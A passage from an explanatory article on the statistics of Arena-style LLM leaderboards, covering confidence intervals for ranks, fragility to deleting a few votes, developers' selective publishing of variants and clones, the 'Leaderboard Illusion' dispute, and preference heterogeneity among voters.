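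A model's best rank is the one it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every rival's were at the bottom, and its worst rank is the one it would have in the reverse case. Four invented models illustrate the rule, with vote counts that would give such margins by the rule of thumb.

| Model | Votes | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 12,900 | 1,520 ± 6 | 1,514 to 1,526 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
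| F | 18,500 | 1,512 ± 5 | 1,507 to 1,517 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| G | 1,160 | 1,505 ± 20 | 1,485 to 1,525 | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| H | 18,500 | 1,494 ± 5 | 1,489 to 1,499 | 4 | 3 to 4 |

G is new and has too few votes to rule out any rank for it, which also makes the other models' ranks less certain. Without G, the spread for H would be a single rank, because E and F are both clearly above H.

Two models' rank spreads can overlap even when their score intervals don't, so Arena's announcement is wrong to call every pair of models with overlapping spreads tied. The spreads of E and H both include third place, although the bottom of E's score interval is 15 points above the top of H's. Comparing two models' scores is therefore a better test of whether the data separate them than comparing their rank spreads.

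Checking whether two score intervals overlap is also a poor test. It is too strict, because the errors of E and F are unlikely to reach their worst values in opposite directions at once. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 points, rather than the 11 points from adding the margins. The measured gap is 8 points, so a test of this pair alone would put E ahead even though the intervals overlap.

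The same rule becomes too lenient for a long list of models. Two equally good models with equally precise scores will have non-overlapping intervals by chance only 0.6% of the time. But 15 equally good models form 105 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair will have non-overlapping intervals is about 26%.

### Intervals that are valid together

A 95% interval may miss the true score 5% of the time, so we should expect about 21 misses among the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard. A model's rank also depends on its rivals' scores, so an error in a rival's interval can make the model's rank spread wrong even if its own interval is right.

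In *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations*, Klein, Wright and Wieczorek (2020) use the same counting rule as Arena to rank American states by average travel time to work. They prove that if the underlying intervals are all correct together with at least 95% probability, so are the ranges of ranks. Intervals that are only individually correct with 95% probability don't guarantee this. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the intervals. With 427 models, it nearly doubles every margin, so a margin of 22 points becomes 42.

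Arena says that its confidence intervals stayed the same when it introduced rank spreads, so the spreads don't jointly guarantee that the whole table is right 95% of the time. Chiang and colleagues had proposed an approximate ranking with a joint guarantee in 2024. It required a correction that, they noted, makes the intervals looser. Arena's spreads are still more informative than a single rank.

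Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, obtain narrower ranges by working with differences between scores. Their procedure, applied to a leaderboard, has four steps:

1. Estimate the gap between every pair of models, with its standard error.
2. Simulate the random errors in all the gaps together many times, and record the largest error each time, measured in standard errors.
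3. Take the 95th percentile of these largest errors and use it in place of 1.96 to compute an interval for each gap.
4. For each model, count the rivals whose gap intervals put them clearly above it or clearly below it. With *K* models, the rank lies between 1 plus the number above and *K* minus the number below.

The result is a set of simultaneous intervals, which hold for all the ranks at once. If a reader cares about only one model, the analyst can use only the gaps that involve that model. The resulting marginal interval is often narrower, but it is valid for that model alone. In simulations by Mogstad and colleagues, Klein and colleagues' method generally gave much wider ranges. A later Census Bureau report, *A Joint Confidence Region for a Ranking Based on Differences* (2024), proves that, under a certain condition, using differences leaves no more uncertainty than using separate intervals.

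Mogstad and colleagues show that bootstrapping the ranks directly, by recording each model's rank in every redrawn sample, doesn't give confidence intervals with the stated coverage when there are more than two competitors. The method does especially badly when the competitors' true scores are close, as they usually are at the top of a leaderboard.

*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) uses Tukey's test, a standard method for comparing all pairs of averages. For 15 models with equally precise scores, Tukey's margin is 3.4 standard errors of the gap between two scores, instead of the 1.96 used for a single pair. Telling two of the models apart therefore takes about three times as many votes as it would if they were the only two being compared. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) adapts the difference-based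 approach to data in which people choose a favourite from several options.

The ranges are wide on real Arena votes. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) ranks ten models using a public dataset of about 140,000 votes. It drops ties and lets each model's score depend on the type of prompt. For creative writing, DeepSeek-R1 came first with a range of 1 to 7, and Qwen-Max came sixth with a range of 1 to 10. Only two of the 100 ranges reported for the ten models and ten types of prompt contain a single rank, and one of these puts Grok-4 first on prompts that call for specific answers.

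The paper describes Grok-4's result as statistically supported dominance, but the 100 ranges are marginal, so up to five of them could be wrong even if the method works perfectly. Picking out the most striking of the 100 makes an error more likely. The estimates also apply only to prompts with exactly one category label, and many real prompts have several.

None of these intervals measures how much a ranking depends on particular votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* finds that removing a few chosen votes can change rankings, even those based on bootstrap intervals.

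### Which number to sort by

A leaderboard has to list models in some order even when the data don't determine one. Arena sorts by the estimated score. A leaderboard could also sort by the posterior mean, which is the average of a model's plausible scores after combining the prior with the votes, or by the lower end of the confidence interval. TTS Arena, where people compare computer-generated speech, displays the estimated rating but sorts by the lower bound so that a model can't reach the top with "a handful of lucky wins", according to its *Ranking* page.

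The table compares the three rules for four models whose opponents all have a score of 1,500. The posterior mean uses a normal prior centred on 1,500 with a standard deviation of 40 points.

| Model | Record | Estimate | Posterior mean | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, established | 600 of 1,000 | 1,570 | 1,565 | 1,548 |
| Strong newcomer | 64 of 100 | 1,600 | 1,555 | 1,529 |
| Weak, established | 400 of 1,000 | 1,430 | 1,435 | 1,408 |
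| Weak newcomer | 36 of 100 | 1,400 | 1,445 | 1,329 |

Sorting by the estimate favours newcomers that have started well, whether through quality or luck. Sorting by the posterior mean moves all newcomers towards the middle, so the strong one loses first place and the weak one is no longer last. Sorting by the lower bound favours no newcomers. The strong one ranks second and the weak one ranks last, 79 points behind an established model, compared with only 30 points on the estimate.

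TTS Arena lists a model after 100 votes and marks it as preliminary until it has 300. It also pulls scores lightly towards the average, an effect it says disappears within a few hundred votes. By the rule of thumb, a new model with 100 votes will on average sort about 47 points below an equally good model with 1,000. At 300 votes the gap is still 18 points. Sorting by the lower bound therefore partly ranks models by age, and it rewards developers who can collect votes quickly.

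This caution makes sense for someone who is choosing a voice model for a product and would suffer more from a bad choice than from missing a slightly better one. In reward learning, where the same idea is called pessimism, it guards against choosing answers that look good only because there is little data on them. But the lower bound is a misleading measure of which model people prefer, because it penalizes a model for having few votes.

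Ranking by posterior means can perform poorly, according to earlier statistical work cited by Klein and colleagues, and the order depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues suggest using the posterior more directly, to calculate the probability that one model is better than another. With a flat prior, the strong newcomer in the table has a 78% chance of being better than the strong established model, but with the 40-point prior the chance is 36%.

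## How a few votes or a choice among variants can decide first place

Arena always lists a single leader, even when the data barely separate the top models. First place can then depend on a few votes, or on which of several versions a developer chose to publish.

### Searching for the votes that matter most

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes an analyst could delete to change which model ranks first. This is a worst-case test because the analyst chooses which votes to delete. Trying every combination is impractical, since testing just the pairs in a dataset of 57,477 votes would require 1.65 billion Bradley–Terry fits.

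They instead estimate every vote's influence from a single fit. Deleting vote *v* changes the gap between models *i* and *j* by approximately

$$\Delta(\hat u_i-\hat u_j)\approx -(e_i-e_j)^{\top}H^{-1}x_v\,(y_v-p_v)$$

The symbols *x*, *y*, *p* and *H* mean the same as in the sandwich formula for confidence intervals, and the vector in the first bracket picks out the gap between the two scores. The last bracket is the difference between the result and the prediction, so unexpected results have the most influence. (The paper's appendix prints an extra factor of *p*(1 − *p*), probably by mistake, since it would give big upsets less influence than mild ones.)

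The test has four steps:

1. Fit all the votes and find the two models that are closest in score, with one inside the top *k* and the other outside. For first place, *k* is 1.
2. Select the votes whose deletion should shrink the gap between them most, up to a set share of the data.
3. Delete those votes and fit the Bradley–Terry model again, exactly.
4. Stop if the two models have changed places. Otherwise, move on to the next-closest pair.

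Huang and colleagues confirm each reversal with an exact refit, so every reversal they report is real. But the approximation can miss votes that matter only in combination, so a smaller set of votes might have been enough to cause a reversal, and a leaderboard that passes the test may still be fragile.

The table gives the results for five datasets of human votes. The last column uses Arena's earlier ranking rule, which let several models share first place if their confidence intervals overlapped.

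| Dataset | Total votes | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of votes | Deletions that changed the group sharing first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

Using intervals usually made first place harder to change. On Search Arena, however, changing it took fewer deletions, because the first-place group changes as soon as one more model joins it.

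MT-bench was the most robust of the five. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because its 80 questions were carefully designed and its 58 judges were experts, most of them graduate students. But MT-bench compares only six models, and their tests on Chatbot Arena show how much the gaps between models matter. When they removed all votes involving the second-placed model, changing the leader meant deleting 38 votes instead of 2. When they removed the second to fifth models, it took 63. Using a language model as judge instead of people made no consistent difference to robustness.

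### Why two losses were enough

The top two models in the Chatbot Arena dataset were preview versions of GPT-4, and the two deleted votes were losses by the runner-up. One voter asked how to write Python classes that others can install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model. The other asked for C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred the suggestions from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th.

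Upsets like these have a large effect because the fitted equation considers them so unlikely. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, deleting a loss raises a model's score by about

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{p}{\sum_v p_v(1-p_v)}$$

points, where *p* is the model's predicted chance of winning that vote and the sum runs over all its votes. Consider a model with 5,000 votes and an average *p*(1 − *p*) of 0.2. Deleting a loss to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time raises its score by a sixth of a point, about twice the effect of deleting a loss to an equal. Deleting a win over the same weak opponent lowers the score by only a nineteenth as much. Two upsets therefore cost such a model about a third of a point, so they could decide first place only if the two leaders were practically level.

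The lower ranks were just as fragile. Three deletions changed which model came fifth, and one was enough to change which came tenth.

When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it rated the GPT-4 answer as clearly better in both cases. This doesn't justify deleting the votes, because some people will prefer the weaker model's answer for reasons of their own, and the Bradley–Terry equation gives the weaker model a small chance of winning. Deleting only upsets will inflate the scores of all strong models.

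### What the worst case adds to a confidence interval

Confidence intervals describe how much scores would vary across different random samples of votes. Huang and colleagues also tested deleting votes at random. When they deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the original leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. On the other datasets, deleting 1% at random never changed the leader.

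The worst-case test measures how much a conclusion depends on a few votes in the collected dataset. It doesn't assume that votes are independent, which is useful when the same people vote repeatedly. But it doesn't estimate the probability that the ranking is wrong, and finding that two votes decided first place doesn't show that the runner-up is better.

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) show that this kind of fragility can persist in a large dataset, even if the statistical model is exactly right. They trace it to a signal that is weak relative to the noise in individual observations. In economics, they found that dropping less than 1% of a sample could often reverse the sign and significance of an estimated effect.

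A lead can be statistically clear and still depend on a small share of the votes. If two models are compared only with each other and one wins 51% of the votes, it leads by about 7 rating points. After 10,000 votes it has 5,100 wins and 4,900 losses, so deleting 200 of its wins makes the two level. After a million votes, the 95% margin on the lead is only 0.7 points, but deleting 2% of the votes, all wins for the leader, still erases it. A simple count of wins has the same weakness as a Bradley–Terry fit. In Huang and colleagues' data on 109,892 basketball games, deleting 17 games changed the top team.

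The percentages for the large arenas are tiny partly because the denominator includes votes between models nowhere near the top. Suppose the second model on Arena's text leaderboard, 7 points behind the first, had 20,000 votes with the same average *p*(1 − *p*) of 0.2. Deleting about 180 losses to opponents it should beat nine times in ten would close the gap. Those losses are 0.002% of the leaderboard's 9.2 million votes but 0.9% of the model's own, and the second figure better reflects how much evidence about the model would have to be removed.

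### Publishing the best of several variants

Developers can't delete votes, but they can choose among scores. A developer can enter several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels and release only the one with the highest score. Even if all the variants are equally good, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will usually belong to a variant that was lucky. The average inflation of the best score is

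$$\text{bias} = c_M \times \text{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error of each score and *c* is the expected value of the largest of *M* draws from a standard normal distribution. After 1,000 votes against equal opponents, the standard error is about 11 points. For 27 variants *c* is 2.0, so the best of them will look about 22 points too good.

| Equally good variants | *c* | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
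|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the advantage comes from the first ten variants. Adding votes reduces it, and four times as many votes halve it.

Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score is partly a real improvement. If the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each score has a standard error of 11, the highest score will be about 46 points above the family's average. On average, the variant with that score is 35 points better than the family's average, and the leaderboard overstates its strength by the other 11 points, which are luck.

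Votes that arrive after the choice do not share the lucky errors. If a variant had *n* votes when the developer chose it and has since received *m* more, and the leaderboard pools them all, the remaining inflation is

$$\text{bias} \times \frac{n}{n+m}$$

A 22-point inflation after 1,000 test votes thus drops to 11 points after 1,000 more votes and to about 2 after 9,000 more. If the leaderboard discards the test votes, the inflation disappears immediately, but the score is again less precise.

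### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of letting a few large developers benefit from this kind of selection. They combined several sources covering 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

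Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that handle images. They called this private testing an unstated policy that favoured certain companies, because developers could test many variants without publishing the scores of those they rejected.

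Arena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also pointed to a policy public since March 2024, and a blog post from that month by LMSYS (2024) does describe working with commercial and open-source developers on "preview testing". But Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow developers to test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one had left this unclear. A smaller developer could have known about preview testing without knowing that its rivals were testing dozens of variants at once.

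Singh and colleagues simulated how much choosing the best of several variants inflates a score, but they report the result inconsistently. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first figure and about 27 to produce the second. Both standard deviations are well above the 11 points of noise in a score based on 1,000 votes.

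Arena objected that the researchers had picked this spread arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the simulation, adds that they had mixed real differences between variants with random error, and that only the error is a problem. In Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, the inflation was about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. This fits the calculation above, which gives 14 points without ties and 11 to 12 if 35% of votes are ties.

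Arena is therefore right that selection among identical models doesn't add 100 points. But its claim that the effect is minimal is harder to accept when 7 points separate first place from second. Its figure is also based on 3,000 votes, and at 1,000 votes, the minimum in its current policy, the inflation would be about 19 points.

Identical models can receive different scores on Arena. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

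Arena answered that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the scores agreed within the expected error. The 17-point gap is consistent with this, because each score had a margin of about 21 points, which makes the gap only 1.1 times its standard error. But Singh and colleagues had argued that chance alone could improve a model's position, and the experiment illustrates that. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model.

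In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer that tested several variants finished ahead of a rival that had better models on average but submitted only one. Arena responds to this kind of argument by saying that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. If the chosen variant really is better than the rival's only entry, its higher rank is correct. The rival's complaint is then about unequal opportunity to search for a good variant, which fresh votes can't settle the way they can settle a complaint about inflated scores.

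**Unequal sampling.** On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Arena put it at 40.9% and criticised a figure of 8.8% for leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models only, and 61.4% for proprietary ones. Subtracting the proprietary share leaves 38.6% for all open models, close to Arena's figure.

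Showing a model more often makes its score more precise without directly raising it, but it also gives the developer more prompts and conversations to train on. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on a test called Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that Arena-Hard can't show how human voters would react, because it uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues note that the test's results correlate closely with Arena's scores. But a correlation across existing models doesn't show that a model trained on Arena's prompts would gain as much with voters as it gained on the test.

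Singh and colleagues counted 205 public models, out of 243, that Arena had almost stopped showing, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model can't be compared directly with newer ones, so its rank relative to them depends on indirect comparisons. Arena didn't dispute the count in its reply and promised to mark retired models clearly.

### What Arena changed afterwards

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, explicitly lets developers test several variants before a release. Arena also promises to publish a list of every model retired from battles. A developer that puts a model on Arena before its official release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Singh and colleagues had complained that nothing guaranteed this.

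In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Arena instead introduced a "preliminary" tag, which applies regardless of the number of variants but isn't removed at a fixed number of votes. Even 2,000 fresh votes might not have been enough. Picking the best of 27 variants with 1,000 votes each inflates the score by 22 points. If Arena pools test votes and fresh votes, 2,000 fresh votes would reduce that inflation to 7 points, which is as large as the top text model's lead.

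Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant and to set a public limit on private tests, for example three at a time. These measures would limit selection most directly, but Arena adopted neither. Under its current policy, Arena tells only the developer how an unreleased variant did, then removes the variant from the site. The developer can also withdraw a variant before its test ends, and only the system's capacity limits the number of variants. If a model is already public, Arena won't stop a test once it has begun and always releases the score.

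Singh and colleagues asked Arena to return to the sampling rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, which favours the pairs with the most uncertain results. Arena's current rules still let it adjust sampling for "overall user experience", but they no longer name new and leading models as the ones it may show more often.

### When a prior corrects the winner's score

Shrinkage can remove the inflation without new votes if the prior is right. If the true strengths of a developer's variants are normally distributed, the analyst can compute the weights as in empirical Bayes, using the family of variants instead of the whole pool. These weights are right for every variant, including the one with the highest score, so the analyst doesn't need a separate correction for selection. If the variants are identical, their true strengths have zero variance, and shrinkage correctly gives each one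 the family's average. When all the variants have the same number of votes, shrinkage lowers the top variant's estimated strength but doesn't change which variant looks best.

The table again covers the 27 variants whose strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points around a family average of 1,500. The winner's score averages 1,546, and its true strength averages 1,535.

| Prior | Centre | Standard deviation | Estimate for the winner | Error |
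|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1,546 | +11 |
| Correct | 1,500 | 20 | 1,535 | 0 |
| Too wide | 1,500 | 100 | 1,545 | +10 |
| Too narrow | 1,500 | 5 | 1,508 | −27 |
| Wrong centre | 1,400 | 20 | 1,512 | −23 |

A prior wide enough for a whole leaderboard removes almost none of the inflation, because differences of 46 points are common among several hundred models. The default penalties in current ranking software are even wider, so they have the same problem. A prior that is too narrow, or centred on the average of a weaker group, creates an error more than twice as large as the one it was meant to correct.

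The right prior depends on how the developer's variants differ, and their scores are the best evidence of that. A leaderboard operator who receives only the winner's score can't calculate the average or spread of the variants' scores. Arena has the scores of all the variants it tested and could calculate both, but outside analysts can't check or repeat the calculation while those scores are private. Rescoring the winner using only new votes is simpler because it requires no assumption about the rejected variants.

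### Near-identical entries on a public leaderboard

Publishing every score would not end the advantage of entering many variants. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies developers that publish all their models but care mainly about the rank of the best one. Each extra copy of a model, called a clone, collects its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

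A clone also competes with every other model, which changes all the scores slightly and could hurt the developer that entered it. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small as the numbers of models and votes grow. With enough of both, a developer benefits from entering another copy if its model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard the developer cares about. The result holds even if the Bradley–Terry equation describes voters perfectly, because the advantage comes from the limited number of votes.

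They estimated the size of this advantage by treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, simulating new votes, and adding up to five clones of one model at a time. Some models rose at least seven places with a single clone. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and long conversations, which have fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Clones helped most where many models had similar scores. They did little for the top models, since a model that never ranks below third can rise by two places at most.

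Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank to remove the incentive. Each developer ranks its own models, and the leaderboard then fits the scores as usual but doesn't let a model score higher than any model that its developer ranked above it:

$$\check u_j = \min\{\hat u_k : k = j \text{ or the developer ranked } k \text{ above } j\}$$

Cohere would have had to name one of its two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B as the better model in advance. If it had named the copy that scored 1,052, both copies would have received 1,052. If it had named the other, the scores would have stayed at 1,069 and 1,052. The developer's best score is always that of the copy it named, so on average a second copy doesn't raise it. This works without detecting clones, which would be difficult without access to the models' weights.

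The developer's ranking works like a prior. If every developer ranks its models correctly, using these rankings cannot increase the largest error in any score. In the simulations with correct rankings, clones gained almost no places on average, and the overall order was closer to the true one. Even when the rankings were moderately wrong, the order was usually more accurate than under the current method.

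The correction can only lower scores, however, so it introduces its own bias. If a developer enters three equally good models and each score has a standard error of 11 points, the model it ranks last will on average score 9 points too low. A developer may also have reasons to rank its models dishonestly. One that hopes to lead the table of open-weight models might rank its open model above a stronger closed one, so that if the closed model scores low by chance, the open model's score isn't lowered too. And if a developer is wrong about its models, the error remains in the basic method's scores no matter how many votes arrive.

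Hays and colleagues offer two variants to address these problems. One ignores the developer's ranking of two models once their confidence intervals stop overlapping, so mistakes disappear as votes accumulate. The other applies the correction separately within each leaderboard, which removes the reason to rank models dishonestly but can order the same two models differently on different leaderboards.

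All these methods assume that developers enter their models at the same time. On a live site, a developer could enter a clone, wait for its score, and then enter another and rank it above the first. The developer could repeat this until one of the copies got a high score by luck. The method as proposed does not prevent this.

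## What one vote per person cannot reveal

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a single score, so it treats all voters as sharing one ranking and their disagreements as chance. This is in effect a prior that fixes the variation between people at zero, so no number of votes can overcome it. The assumption does little harm when people's preferences are similar, but it can mislead when some people care much more than others about which model they get.

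### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Suppose each person gets some benefit, or utility, from each model, on a scale from 0 to 1. When she compares models A and B, she votes for A with probability

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(u_A-u_B)\bigr)$$

Here *u* is her own utility, and the choice slope β sets how reliably she votes for the model that is better for her. The table shows a population of two groups with a slope of 10:

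| Group | Better model | Utility gap | A's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of users | A | 0.1 | 73.1% |
| 30% of users | B | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| All users | B, on average | 0.08 | 51.4% |

A wins 51.4% of the votes and leads by about 10 Elo points. Yet B has the higher average utility, because 30% of people prefer B by 0.5 while 70% prefer A by only 0.1, and 0.3 × 0.5 is more than 0.7 × 0.1.

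The two measures disagree because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. The minority's utility gap is five times the majority's, but it moves their votes only about twice as far from an even split. If the minority's gap doubled, A would still win 51.2% of the votes.

More voters don't help if each votes once. After about 5,000 votes, a typical 95% interval would exclude zero and put A ahead. A does win more votes, but a population in which everyone found A better by just 0.0055 would also give A 51.4%. With one vote per person, the two populations produce the same data, although A has the higher average utility in this one and B in the other.

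In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove that no way of counting the votes avoids this problem. Their proof uses a population whose votes split evenly between every pair of models. With a slope of 10, for example, 4.8% of users might value one specialised model at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 95.2% value the specialised model at 0 and all others at 0.01. The two groups' votes cancel out, so nothing in the data identifies the specialised model, even though its average utility is 0.048, about five times that of any other model. If there are many models, a ranking method will usually fail to put it first.

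For any slope, the ratio between the best model's average utility and that of the method's choice can be at least close to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited voters. This is about 5 at a slope of 10 but only 1.08 at a slope of 1, where the curve is nearly straight. Bradley–Terry scores have a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues show that their worst-case ratio is at most the square of this expression, or 25 at a slope of 10, if the two models in each comparison are chosen independently. If some pairs appear much more often than others, the ratio can be unlimited. They raise this as a concern about Arena, though weighting votes by the rarity of the pair should reduce it.

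### Asking the same person again

Repeated votes can distinguish the two populations. If everyone compared A and B twice, 72% of people in the 70/30 population would vote the same way both times, compared with only 50% in the population where everyone prefers A by 0.0055.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeated votes are needed to rank models by average utility. A context is one person with one task. The analyst samples many contexts and collects *d* independent votes in each on the same pair of models, then estimates the utility gap in each context and averages the estimates. The required *d* depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

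The obvious method uses maximum likelihood in each context and limits the estimated gap to the possible range, −1 to 1. This limit biases the estimates. If the true gap is 1, for example, sampling noise can lower an estimate but can't raise it. With *d* votes per context, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, as does the typical error in a win rate. Sampling more people doesn't remove the bias, because their estimates have it too. Bringing it below Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² votes per context. For a Δ of 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 votes from each person on each task.

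A better method starts by writing the utility gap as a series, where *p* is the person's chance of voting for A:

$$\beta\,(u_A-u_B)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

With *d* votes, the analyst can estimate the first *d* terms without bias. If A won *w* of them, Aiyer and Shao replace the usual ln(*w*/(*d* − *w*)) with

$$H_w-H_{d-w}, \qquad H_w = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1w$$

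The expected value of this expression is exactly the sum of the first *d* terms. The missing terms shrink exponentially as *d* grows, so the required number of votes rises only with log(1/Δ). A randomised version stops after a random number of votes and gives extra weight to the later terms it reaches. In experiments, it needed an average of only 1 to 2.24 votes per context, but its estimates are noisier.

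No method can do better than this logarithmic rate. The probability of any record of *d* votes is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *d*, so the data determine only the population averages of *p*, *p*², …, *p*ᵈ. Two populations can have the same averages and still differ in average utility, because the logarithm in the series is not a polynomial. The largest possible difference between such populations shrinks exponentially with *d*, so a logarithmic number of votes is necessary as well as sufficient.

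In the 70/30 example, the corrected method ranks B first once each person has voted five times. The obvious method does so from three votes, so its weakness shows only in harder cases. With 20 votes each, the corrected method estimates B's lead at 0.034 on average, less than half of the true 0.08. The logarithmic result treats the slope as fixed. At a slope of 1, the exponential factor in the error bound falls by 27% with each extra vote, but at a slope of 10 it falls by only 0.005%.

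Aiyer and Shao also ran simulations based on Arena's public dataset of about 140,000 votes. They sorted the prompts into 30 clusters, fitted scores within each, and used the scores to construct utilities for five models, with averages 0.005 apart. With the real mix of prompts, the obvious method found the right order from one vote per context, given enough contexts. They then reweighted the clusters by up to a factor of five, choosing the weights to make that method fail. It now needed 96 votes per context, while the corrected method needed four. With 32 votes per context, the obvious method found the right order in 3% of runs with 100,000 contexts and in none with a million or more.

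These results suggest that the worst case is not typical of Arena, but they are only mildly reassuring. The simulation used a slope of 1, at which the better option wins only 73% of votes even when the utility gap is as large as possible. It also modeled differences between types of prompt, but not between people who ask similar questions.

Collecting repeat votes from each person would also be difficult. Arena's early data averaged 2.7 votes per person, mostly on different prompts and models. Asking someone to judge the same two answers again would mainly test their memory, so the models would need to write new answers each time.

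### Average benefit or majority support

Average utility is not the only reasonable target. In the example, 70% of users are better off with A, so an organisation that wants to give everyone an equal say would choose A. Average utility better suits a company that must pick one model for all its staff and wants the greatest total benefit.

A Bradley–Terry score doesn't measure how many users prefer A or how consistently they vote for it. Here, 70% of users prefer A, but it gets only 51.4% of the votes because its supporters vote less consistently than other users. If 65% preferred A, it would get just 47.8% of the votes and rank second. Counting supporters accurately therefore also takes several votes per person.

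Even repeated votes can't determine average utility on their own, because they depend only on the slope multiplied by the utility gap. Suppose the minority in the example votes more carefully, with a slope of 50 and a gap of only 0.1. Their votes would look the same however often they voted, but A would have the higher average utility, by 0.04. Both papers avoid this by assuming that everyone has the same slope. But a person may vote consistently because she cares a lot, because she reads carefully, or because her question has an answer she can check.

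Majority support doesn't require comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which is a good reason to use it for a public leaderboard. But it gives strong preferences no extra weight, even when there is good evidence for them. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as a minimal requirement for serving a diverse population, while Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether it is the right target.

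### More items or more raters

An organisation that pays for judgments can choose how to spread them. It can buy one judgment on each of 1,000 items, or 20 on each of 50. If the goal is an average score, the choice is simple. Suppose *N* items each get *K* judgments from different people, with a total budget of *B* = *NK*. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{K}\right)=\frac{K\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{B}$$

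where the two σ² terms are the variances between items and between raters of the same item. A larger *K* makes this worse, so one rater per item is best, provided that a new item costs no more than a second judgment on an old one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. Studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

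The answer can change if the goal is to match the full range of human opinion. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated two models that label items such as comments and tweets. Model A's labels followed the same distribution as people's, while model B's were partly random. The researchers looked for the smallest budget at which a significance test could tell the models apart, using simulations fitted to five sets of human labels:

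| Human labels | Budget, majority label | Raters per item | Budget, full distribution | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
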